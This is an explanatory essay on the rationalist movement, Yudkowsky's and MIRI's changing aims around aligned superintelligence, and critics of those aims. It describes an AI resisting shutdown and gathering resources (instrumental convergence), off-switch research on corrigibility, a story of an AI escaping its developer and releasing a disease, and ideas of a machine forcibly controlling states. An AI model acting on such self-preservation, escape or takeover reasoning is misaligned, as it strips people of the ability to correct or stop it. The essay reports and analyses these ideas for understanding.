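# The rationalist goal of building an aligned superintelligence, and its critics

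## Who are the rationalists, and what is an aligned superintelligence?

The rationalist community grew up in the 2000s around a handful of blogs. Its members set out to reason better by learning how human judgement goes wrong and by letting evidence change their beliefs. The name is unrelated to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes, who thought that reason could reach important truths without the senses. Many of them came to think that artificial intelligence was the most important thing to reason about. In their view, a machine far more capable than any person could remove most of the dangers humanity faces or destroy humanity, depending mainly on the machine's goals.

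### The community

The rationalist movement's founding figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI. In November 2006, he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to a group blog called Overcoming Bias. In February 2009, Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, where anyone could register and write. The posts, which readers call the Sequences, are still the movement's basic text. They teach Bayesian inference, which means giving each belief a probability and raising or lowering it by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. They also explain the cognitive biases that psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman had documented. Yudkowsky also spent five years writing a long work of fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. Ten years after he finished it, more LessWrong readers said they had found the site through the story than by any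 other route.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who became known on LessWrong, matters nearly as much. He started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and replaced it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. His audience is much larger than LessWrong's and less focused on AI.

The movement's institutions cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area, where many members also share houses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped create as the Singularity Institute, researches AI safety. Its president, Nate Soares, and Yudkowsky wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title summarizes its thesis. The Center for Applied Rationality teaches reasoning techniques in multi-day workshops. Lightcone Infrastructure, a small non-profit, runs LessWrong and a conference campus in Berkeley.

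Technology founders have supplied much of the movement's money. Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Dustin Moskovitz of Facebook, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk have given to institutions close to the movement or otherwise backed its leading figures. The movement has in turn steered hundreds of millions of dollars to companies, laboratories and think tanks that share its aims. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also provided money until it collapsed in 2022. Its bankruptcy administrators later tried to recover about $5 million from Lightcone.

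The community's boundaries are unclear, and its members argue about them. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) covers 5,975 readers. Of those who answered the question, about 13% identified as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, 44% said "sorta" and 44% said no. Even in LessWrong's own 2024 reader survey, fewer than half of respondents gave a plain yes when asked if they belonged to the LessWrong community.

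The movement closest to rationalism is effective altruism, which tries to do the most good per unit of money or effort and has become a large funder of AI safety work. In the same LessWrong survey, 26% called themselves members of it and 31% said "sorta". The share of effective altruists who had first heard of their movement through LessWrong fell from 31% in one 2014 survey to 8% by 2020. Transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, also overlaps with rationalism, though more as an interest than a practice. Of 262 LessWrong readers, 13 had arranged, or were arranging, to have their bodies frozen after death in the hope of revival, and 66 more said they would like to. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres treat all of these movements as parts of one ideology, which they call TESCREAL. The community's edges also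 include "post-rationalists", who found it dogmatic, and breakaway groups that turned on its institutions.

### Superintelligence, alignment and existential risk

A superintelligence is an artificial system that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means a machine that can do most of the work humans do about as well as they do, which also falls short of superintelligence. Many rationalists expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, since one of the jobs it could take over is AI research.

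An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour fit what people want or what is good for them. These standards can conflict, as when a gambler wants help placing his next bet but would be better off stopping. Alignment also depends on which people count, since the world's eight billion people want incompatible things. Researchers who say they are working on alignment sometimes mean only that a system should do what its operator intends, while others mean that it should be good for humanity. The first goal is probably easier to achieve, and it would leave a great deal of power with the operator.

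Even the modest standard is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose a family tells a household robot to make sure that there are never dirty dishes in the sink. The robot could wash the dishes, but throwing them away is quicker and satisfies the instruction just as well. If the family forbids that, a cleverer robot may work out that dishes get dirty because people cook, and lock the kitchen. The robot isn't malicious. It follows the instruction, which left out nearly everything the family cared about because people don't think to mention things they take for granted, such as being able to cook. Making the robot more skilled doesn't help, because a more skilled robot can find more solutions that the family never thought to rule out.

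Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition depends more on permanence than on the number of deaths, so a worldwide tyranny that could never be overthrown would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. A plague that killed half of humanity would not count if the survivors could rebuild.

### Why rationalists expect harmful goals by default

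Rationalists use "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at choosing actions that achieve a goal. In that sense, a very intelligent system could have almost any goal, a claim that the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. Such a system might understand what people value without valuing it too, just as a con man can understand what matters to his victims without caring about it himself. The thesis alone shows only that a very intelligent system with terrible goals is possible. To argue that one is likely, rationalists point to how companies make AI. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting a vast network of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than by writing a goal into it. Many different goals could produce equally good scores in training but lead to different behaviour in a situation that the training never covered. Much of the argument depends on whether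 training still produces goals close to what the engineers intended, and informed people disagree about that.

The other half of the argument is about what a system would do to pursue a goal that was slightly off. Nearly every goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running, has plenty of resources and can stop others from changing its aims. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. The dish robot doesn't need a survival instinct to resist being switched off, because dirty plates pile up while it is off. Its owner could still switch it off, but humans might not be able to stop a superintelligence. They would be in its way because they are the most likely to shut it down and because they use land, energy and materials that it could use for its own goal. The argument doesn't assume malice or a strange goal, only a goal that leaves out something people need. It does assume a system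 that plans far ahead and pursues its goal across many situations. A program that answers a question and then stops has little use for power. How closely future systems will resemble the planner is partly an engineering choice, though rationalists point out that planners are more useful and that companies will want to sell them.

### What LessWrong readers believe

Volunteers have surveyed LessWrong's readers in most years since 2009, and the site's *Surveys* page collects the results. The 2024 survey, which closed in early January 2025, had 279 respondents, half as many as the year before and far fewer than the 3,083 in 2016. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the results reflect the views of committed readers rather than those of all visitors.

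| Question to LessWrong readers, 2024 survey | Answers | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe that kills over 90% of humanity by 2100 | 236 | 10% | 30% | 65% |
| Year of the singularity | 201 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 |

(The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee.)

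A median of 30% is startling, but the answers varied widely. A quarter of these readers put the chance at 10% or lower, and another quarter at about 65% or higher, so it is hard to speak of "the rationalist view" of humanity's chances. Yudkowsky and Soares are well towards the pessimistic end of their community. The question also covered every cause, including nuclear war and engineered plagues, so the 30% doesn't show how much of the risk these readers attribute to AI. Nor does the question quite measure existential risk, because survivors might be able to recover from a disaster that killed nine people in ten.

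Other answers suggest that AI is a major concern for the community, but not for every member. About 24% of respondents counted themselves part of the AI alignment community, 29% said "sorta" and 47% said no. In the 2023 survey, readers gave qualified approval to LessWrong filling up with posts on alignment, rating whether this had been good for the world at an average of 6.7 out of 10.

People who work on the problem full time give answers in the same range. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* publishes 59 responses from a February 2026 poll. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25% (the mean was 34%) and the chance of AGI by 2033 at 50%. The poll defined AGI as systems able to automate over 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The respondents were attending a meeting for which people had written memos, and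 these may have swayed their answers. Replying to a commenter, one of the organisers agreed that recent information had probably influenced some attendees, but thought the effect was smaller than the commenter supposed because many had probably answered before reading the memos. A larger problem is that people who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of working on it, so they aren't invited to such meetings.

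### Three versions of the goal

The rationalist movement became famous for its goal of building an aligned superintelligence, but its members disagree about when to build one and whether to build one at all.

Some rationalists want an aligned superintelligence soon, either because they hope for what it could do or because they believe someone will build a superintelligence anyway and want the builder to be careful. Others want one eventually, perhaps decades from now, because they think nobody yet knows how to align such a system and the first serious mistake could leave no chance to try again. Yudkowsky started out trying to build an aligned superintelligence himself, but now wants everyone to stop. A third group wants only to prevent an unaligned superintelligence, and would be satisfied if humanity never built any kind.

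If a worldwide ban on superintelligence lasted forever, the first group would see it as a tragedy, because cures, wealth and perhaps protection from other disasters would be permanently lost. The second group would be relieved for the first fifty years and then increasingly sorry. The third group would have no regrets. If a researcher instead found an alignment method that everyone agreed was reliable, the first two groups would stop disagreeing and both start building. The third group might still ask why anyone should build a superintelligence at all.

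Most public argument treats these positions as one. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns against the race to superintelligence, sorted the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think superintelligence is coming anyway, because of capitalism, China, weak regulation or "Moloch" (Alexander's name for competition that drives everyone towards a result nobody wants), so they would like their own company or country to get there first. Camp B opposes racing, for reasons including loss of control, tyranny and extinction.

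Tegmark's division into Camp A and Camp B is more useful for deciding whom to lobby with than for describing what people want. Camp B includes both people who would wait to build superintelligence and people who would never build it. They can work together for now, since their disagreement won't matter until the race stops. Camp A includes both people who are eager for superintelligence and people who dread it but see no way to prevent it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, called his framing counterproductive.

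No one seems to have counted how many rationalists hold each view. The LessWrong survey did not include the question, and impressions vary. Someone who shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded "with dismay" that most of effective altruism, or at least most of its money and influence, was in Camp A, and as a result no longer really identified with the movement. People who favored delay were once harder to find. In 2022, AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* complained of a notable lack of interest in slowing down within its author's corner of AI safety.

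Critics often treat one of these groups as the whole movement. Those who say rationalists are trying to build a god have the first group in mind, but their charge maklittle sense against someone who would be content with a permanent ban. The accusation that rationalists want to halt progress fits the other two groups, but not a rationalist who works at an AI company because she wants careful people to develop the technology.

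## How did the goal arise, and how did it change?

In 1996 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then 17, wanted somebody to build a superintelligence as soon as possible. In 2025 he asked governments to forbid building one. Throughout those years he believed that a superintelligence would determine humanity's future, but he changed his mind about how hard it would be to give it good goals and whether anyone could do so in time.

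### As fast as possible

Yudkowsky published an essay called *Staring into the Singularity* on his website in November 1996. He thought it would interest every human on Earth. In *Sites* (1996), the email announcing the essay, he said it offered an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

A later version, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), opens with the question of what happens to computing speed once AIs do the research. The blogger Papworth (2005) quoted Yudkowsky's answer in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. Computers were doubling in speed about every two years. Yudkowsky supposed that each doubling takes two years of researchers' work, and that AI researchers would run on the faster machines they designed. Once they matched humans, their first doubling would take two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. The sum 2 +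 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes four, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Yudkowsky expected computers to match the human brain in 2021, and added that he would like to do it sooner. His calculation treats thinking speed as the only limit on research. A chip factory takes years to build however fast its designers think, so at some point the doublings would stop getting shorter.

Yudkowsky once saw no need to worry about the machine's goals, because he thought a superintelligence would be moral. He reasoned that if right and wrong are facts, a mind far better than ours at finding facts would find them, and he assumed that it would then act on them. He has since disowned the idea and explains the error in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*.

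In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He was willing to accept that possibility, reasoning that every earlier generation had died and that it might not be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". In an email, Yudkowsky (1998) quoted Nick Bostrom, who doubted that being superintelligent implies being moral. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent humans are very wicked, and he could not see why wickedness should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. Bostrom later developed this point into the orthogonality thesis.

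The early project also had a safety argument, but it was about nanotechnology. Yudkowsky feared machines that could assemble things atom by atom and copy themselves, and he thought a war fought with them could sterilise the Earth. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building an AI able to redesign itself before such machines were built, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. Volunteers would write its core as open-source software, companies would pay for it as a programming aid, and a non-profit institute would fund the final stage. He defined success as the existence of at least one smarter-than-human being with enough power to prevent catastrophe. If American regulators interfered, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

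According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Yudkowsky founded the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel on 27 July 2000, and its tax filings listed its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By September he had marked large parts of the plan obsolete. He now thought that a small private team could build such an AI without an industry behind it.

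### Friendly AI, still in a hurry

The word "Friendly" was new to the plan. Yudkowsky had started to think about how to give an AI good goals as a fallback, in case there were no moral facts for it to discover. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) developed this fallback at nearly book length. It defines a Friendly AI as one that benefits humans and doesn't harm them, and continues to act this way however intelligent it becomes.

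By then he accepted that a badly made AI could wipe out humanity, but he still thought delay would make things worse. Computing power was growing, and the more of it there is, the less a programmer needs to understand to build an AI. With enough, someone could let programs mutate and compete until one of them turned out to be intelligent. Each year of waiting would therefore let more people build a dangerous AI without making a safe one any easier to build. He expected safety to add no more than about a tenth to the programming hours needed for the rest of the AI, so a careful team need not fall far behind a careless one. He also thought a Friendly AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI, which is an early form of the risk-reduction argument.

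Yudkowsky thought neither regulation nor a ban would work. He predicted that legislators would pass rules that sounded strict, like the laws against harming humans that Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, but that no court could check whether a programmer had understood the problem. In 2000, the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed that humanity give up the most dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky replied that humanity could not make such a decision as a group. The United States might ban AI, and perhaps most other countries would too, but chips would keep improving until a state that ignored the ban could build an AI, and eventually until a lone hacker could. He suggested that anyone who believed in a worldwide ban on computing progress first try banning nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses.

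This is a good argument against the policy that Yudkowsky himself would propose 22 years later.

### Why Yudkowsky stopped

In late 2002, Yudkowsky worked out what the AI he had wanted to build in 1997 would have done. He recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) that, so far as the design made sense at all, it would have killed everyone. In his view, only a tiny share of the goals a powerful AI might have leave any room for people, and a programmer who doesn't know how to pick out those goals is gambling with humanity's survival at very poor odds.

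He decided that taking more care would not be enough. His earlier arguments for running the risk had been careful, but he now thought this made no difference, just as having clever reasons for stepping on a patch of ground doesn't affect whether it is mined. Being the most responsible project in the field would not help either, since that project could still fall short of what the problem required. He thought that he should have said "I don't know how to do this yet" and stopped, although he knew that this would lower his standing among AI researchers, who respected people with code.

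The story comes from Yudkowsky alone, who told it six years later in a series of posts meant to teach readers how to admit a mistake. The documents of 1996 to 2001 confirm that he held the views he says he gave up. They also show that the break was less clear-cut than he remembered. Timelines records that in April 2003 he was still looking for "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them with a book about rationality. That book seems to have become the Sequences. Much of the rationalist community is thus a by-product of an attempt to recruit people to build a superintelligence. In 2009 the institute was still describing LessWrong as a key place to find recruits.

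### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is about which goal to give a superintelligence if someone learns how to give it one. People still argue about Yudkowsky's answer. He started with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Giving Fred box A obeys him without helping him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known the facts. Yudkowsky called what Fred would choose under better conditions his "volition".

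The proposal applies this to everyone at once. The machine would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and better, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where the answers agreed. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, believes hatred is no reason to kill, and would be horrified by the murder if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

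Three measures tell the machine how far to trust such a guess:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the person's eventual wish is.
- **Muddle** is how far the person's wishes contradict each other.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is today.

Agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The machine would also need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow, that would be a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill everyone's life with it. If people's wishes were too chaotic to work out, the machine would ask a programmer or shut down.

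Yudkowsky mainly wanted to keep himself and his colleagues from deciding what is good. Programmers, he wrote, are "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no more of a vote than anyone else. He also wanted to leave room for moral progress. Slavery once seemed normal to most people, and a machine built then to enforce the morals of the day might have preserved it forever. A fixed list of commandments would have the same fault. The machine would therefore use humanity's extrapolated wishes only as a first step, to find out what sort of machine people would want. If they would want none, it should switch itself off.

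Within two days he called the essay obsolete. He had confused a method for asking humanity what it wants with a description of a pleasant place to live, and he came to think his rules about agreement belonged to the description. A machine that had to find a compromise before changing any rule might never be able to correct a mistake in the rules it started with.

LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two remaining problems: nobody knows how to write a program that extrapolates human values, and those values may not converge. Two people who disagree about whether animals matter may go on disagreeing however much they learn, and a machine that acts only on agreement would then do little for animals. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, the computer scientist Hibbard (2005) complained that Yudkowsky discounted the politics of the period before the machine exists.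 Someone has to choose the first method of extrapolation, and Yudkowsky conceded that the programmers would choose this starting point. A government that distrusted them would have little reason to accept their assurance that the method was fair.

Eliezer Yudkowsky always thought that choosing the right goal was easier than the more basic problem of making a machine keep any goal its designers intended. A machine trained to make people smile might cover the solar system in tiny smiling faces, whatever its designers believed about moral progress. By 2022 he had given up on Coherent Extrapolated Volition as the task for a first superintelligence, because it was too complicated to get right on the first attempt. He preferred a "pivotal act", a single limited action that would prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

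### From building to theory

The institute took longer than its founder to stop trying to build AI. In 2007 it hired the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as director of research, and the next year it helped fund his OpenCog project, an attempt at general AI. Goertzel stepped down in 2010. The institute's stated purpose in its tax filings, which Timelines collects, also moved gradually away from building AI.

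| Years | Stated purpose, in short |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly AI that improves itself |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, self-modifying general AI and a research community around it |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology |
| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a good effect, through research and advice, and build one "as necessary" |

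By the time Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the aim was to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", in which machines make themselves smarter and use the added intelligence to find further improvements.

Outside criticism helped push the Singularity Institute towards research. Holden Karnofsky ran GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and in 2012 he explained why it would not recommend the institute. The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and agreed that the complaints about the institute's past competence were largely correct. In 2009, for example, it had reported that former employees had stolen $118,803. Muehlhauser sold its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and in January 2013 renamed the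 organisation the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). That April he announced that MIRI would do less publicity and more mathematics.

The researchers hoped to understand goal-directed machines well enough to prove things about them before anyone built a powerful one. They studied the problem of an AI that designs its own successor. A cautious AI should first prove that the successor will be safe. Suppose that both reason from the same axioms, and that the successor acts only when it can prove an action safe. To trust the successor, the first AI must accept the principle "if these axioms prove that an action is safe, the action is safe". Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that a consistent set of axioms can't prove that principle about itself in general. The first AI could trust a successor that used weaker axioms, but then each generation would reason less well than the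 last.

Another line of work tried to remove an AI's reason to resist its off switch. In their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Soares, Yudkowsky and two co-authors considered giving the AI, whenever someone pressed the switch, exactly as much utility as it lost by shutting down. The AI would then have no reason to resist, but it would also have no reason to keep the switch working or to give one to its successors. The paper ended without a solution.

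MIRI had some successes, notably a method published in 2016 for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. None of this work showed engineers how to make a real system safe. Meanwhile, the field was advancing quickly with neural networks, which engineers train without understanding what goes on inside them, and a theory of idealized logical reasoners explains little about such systems. MIRI started new lines of research, most of which it kept secret, and reported in December 2020 that they had largely failed.

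### How the goal passed to companies

Shane Legg, a researcher from New Zealand, was one of the readers who argued with Yudkowsky in 2008. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg objected that solving safety first would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that waited for the solution was unlikely to be first or to matter. Yudkowsky replied that AI researchers always said someone else would build it first, and that he couldn't see what the problem required until he stopped looking at his rivals.

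Two years later Legg founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010, and Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, who had been funding the institute since 2006. Thiel's venture fund became one of DeepMind's first large investors, and Jaan Tallinn, another of the institute's donors, also invested. Google bought the company in 2014.

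OpenAI began partly as a reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Elon Musk, a DeepMind investor, feared what Google might do with the company. By then, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had introduced technology executives to ideas that Yudkowsky had been developing for a decade. Sam Altman recommended the book in a 2015 blog post, where he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a sequel, he thanked Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and the researcher Dario Amodei for reading drafts. That December, Altman, Musk and others launched OpenAI. Karnofsky joined its board in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the effective altruist funder he then ran, granted OpenAI $30 million.

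Amodei had encountered the argument by 2011, when, according to Timelines, he was on a phone call in which Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed the Singularity Institute. He later led research at OpenAI, left with a group of colleagues who wanted more emphasis on safety, and founded Anthropic with them in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist who ran FTX, led the second, of $580 million.

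In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind raise money when few investors took AGI seriously, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this. The introductions and investments did happen, but Altman was partly teasing Yudkowsky, who thought OpenAI would kill everyone, so his ranking is not a careful assessment.

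Many rationalists make the same charge seriously. Yudkowsky wrote in 2021 that nothing else Musk did could make up for the harm OpenAI's launch had done to humanity's chances, because it had turned early cooperation into a contest over who would own the AI. When Lightcone closed its shared offices in Berkeley in 2023, its head, Oliver Habryka, said he had come to doubt whether the community he was supporting did more good than harm, partly because of its role in the AI companies. In late 2022 Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, praised OpenAI for publishing an alignment plan, although MIRI disagreed with it, and challenged DeepMind and Anthropic to publish theirs. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither had one. In the discussion, a commenter defending MIRI called the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI a bad idea, but allowed that founding an AGI company need not always be one.

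It is hard to say how much sooner powerful AI arrived as a result. The technical advances behind it, such as cheap graphics chips and large neural networks, came mostly from researchers with no connection to LessWrong, and Google had a strong AI group before it bought DeepMind. Rationalists probably had more influence on who led the development of general AI, and on how soon investors took it seriously, than on whether anyone would compete to build it.

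### From theory to prevention

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and would not even put up much of a fight, so people should try to lose less badly. He measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale, raising the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 counts for as much as raising them from even to two to one, since each step doubles them. Someone who thinks that humanity is almost certainly doomed can therefore still do work that counts. The scale also discourages desperate schemes. A person who says "we're finished unless this works" overlooks the many ways a plan can make things worse, and Yudkowsky did not want anyone to break the law or ordinary ethics because of such reasoning. Readers could take the announcement as an April Fools' joke, but they could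 not do the same with *AGI Ruin*, a list of more than forty reasons for expecting the worst, which he published in June.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful. These events gave Yudkowsky a larger audience. He refused to sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* magazine that March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. He wanted states to track every advanced chip sold, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower the limit as training methods became more efficient. He also said they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states would enforce a treaty, and he accepted that enforcing it might be worth some risk of nuclear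 war, but many readers took the airstrike proposal as a call for violence.

In 2001 he had thought a global ban was impossible. He changed his mind partly because he had run out of other ideas, and partly because the technology had developed in a way he did not foresee. He had imagined a clever programmer with an ordinary computer, whom inspectors could never find. But companies trained the leading systems of 2023 on thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. The chips came from very few factories and filled buildings that drew as much electricity as a town. His old argument still has force over the longer term, because builders need fewer chips as methods improve. A legal limit on chips would have to keep falling, and would eventually cover computers that people own for other purposes.

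In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it thought very unlikely to succeed in time. The communication was meant to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI everywhere. Yudkowsky's institute was now lobbying for regulation, though he had once considered moving his project abroad to escape regulators.

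### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to the general public in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", a condition the title omits. They don't say that alignment is impossible, and they would like humanity to have a superintelligence eventually.

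They argue that training rewards behaviour but doesn't determine what the resulting system will want. Their main comparison is with evolution, which "trained" humans to pass on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar, because sweetness was a good sign of energy in our ancestors' environment. Humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but contains almost no energy. An observer who knew only what evolution selected for could not have predicted diet drinks. Similarly, an AI that learned to please its users might acquire preferences that people satisfied during training, but that something else would satisfy better once the AI could make whatever it liked.

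Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that humans would lose a conflict with such a system. They can't say how it would win, and they don't expect to be able to, since someone playing a strong chess program can predict that it will win without predicting its moves. The middle of their book is a story about an AI called Sable, which copies itself out of its developer's control, makes money and influences people online, and releases a disease that leaves humanity dependent on AI for treatment. They offer the story as one possible route, so finding a particular step unlikely doesn't answer the general argument.

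The most important part of their case is that there would be only one real test. Engineers usually learn from failures. An AI too weak to take over can be studied and corrected repeatedly, but the method has to work on the first AI that is strong enough, and by then conditions will have changed, if only because the AI has new options. Their analogies are a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch, and a nuclear reactor, where a small error can grow faster than the operators can react. Both fields have had disasters even though their engineers understood the physics much better than anyone understands the inside of a large neural network.

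Their remedy is a treaty that would put advanced chips where inspectors can watch them and ban research into more efficient training. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without supervision. They hope the time gained could be used to make people smarter, so that people smarter than they are could try alignment again. Yudkowsky had wanted human enhancement for a long time. A reader of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* found a message from December 2002 in which he offered his ideas on the subject to anyone who would spend at least a hundred million dollars a year on it.

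Critics who share Yudkowsky's worry about AI often reject his certainty. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, objected that evolution is a poor guide to training. Evolution did not involve any plan or any inspection of the brains it produced, whereas engineers can test a model in situations they choose, see what goes wrong and retrain it. He also thought that the book relies on a sudden leap from AI too weak to be dangerous to AI that nobody can stop. If capabilities grow in smaller steps, each generation gives some warning about the next, and people can use the systems they already trust to study those they don't. Using trusted systems in this way is close to the OpenAI plan that MIRI had rejected in 2022. Yudkowsky answers that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous, and that people who can't solve the problem themselves would have trouble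 telling a correct solution from a persuasive false one.

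## How could an aligned superintelligence prevent other catastrophes?

Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban superintelligence, but they still want humanity to have one eventually. Many rationalists feel the same, partly because an aligned superintelligence might be able to deal with other threats to humanity's survival, such as nuclear war, engineered plagues and weapons that nobody has invented yet. If it could, never building one would also be dangerous.

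Bostrom (2003) made this risk-reduction argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. If superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk anyway. Once a superintelligence exists, it could reduce or remove other existential risks, such as advanced nanotechnology in the hands of armies or terrorists. If superintelligence comes first, people may never have to face that danger without its help, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, they have to survive it and then the arrival of superintelligence too. He concluded that the total risk is lowest if people build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Because great care takes time, the debate since then has largely been about how much time to spend on it.

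A system that starts out aligned also has to stay aligned. Bostrom thought it would, because a mind whose main goal is to be friendly has no reason to make itself unfriendly, just as someone who cares about you wouldn't take a pill that would make them want to hurt you. He limited this argument to minds with one definite top goal, which he doubted humans have. Modern neural networks may not have one either, so his argument may not apply to them.

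### What a superintelligence might do

Engineered disease is the most concrete case. In January 2020, researchers at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing, manufacturing and authorising it took until December. Someone who designed a plague could make it spread for weeks before anyone fell ill, or release several at once, so defenders would need to be much faster. A superintelligence might spot an unfamiliar germ in sewage samples before hospitals noticed it, predict which treatments were safe before the first human trial, and prepare defences against whole families of viruses. Critics doubt that more intelligence would speed up trials and manufacturing much.

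A superintelligence could also help states avoid war. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, suggests that it could advise leaders on the likely results of their largest decisions and help them coordinate. Wars often leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have, but they may fight anyway because each overestimates its own strength or because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. A superintelligence could tell both governments who would probably win. It could also inspect secret military sites and report only whether a country was keeping its promises, which no human inspector can do without learning other secrets. But each government would have to trust the superintelligence and believe that it was not working for the other.

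A superintelligence could control dangerous technologies without anyone's agreement. Bostrom's 2003 paper lists weapons able to disarm a nuclear power safely among the things a superintelligence would probably invent. A machine with such weapons could also stop people from making plagues or hostile nanotechnology. A "pivotal act" is a much narrower use of the same kind of power. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, argued that humans might not manage this on their own because defence is usually harder to invent than attack. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and nobody has yet built a shield against a nuclear explosion, so nuclear powers protect themselves by threatening to retaliate. He therefore distrusted the plan, common among nanotechnology enthusiasts, to develop the defences before the weapons. Of all the proposed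 mechanisms, forcible control gives the machine the most power. A machine that can disarm every state can also rule them, so it matters greatly whose wishes it follows.

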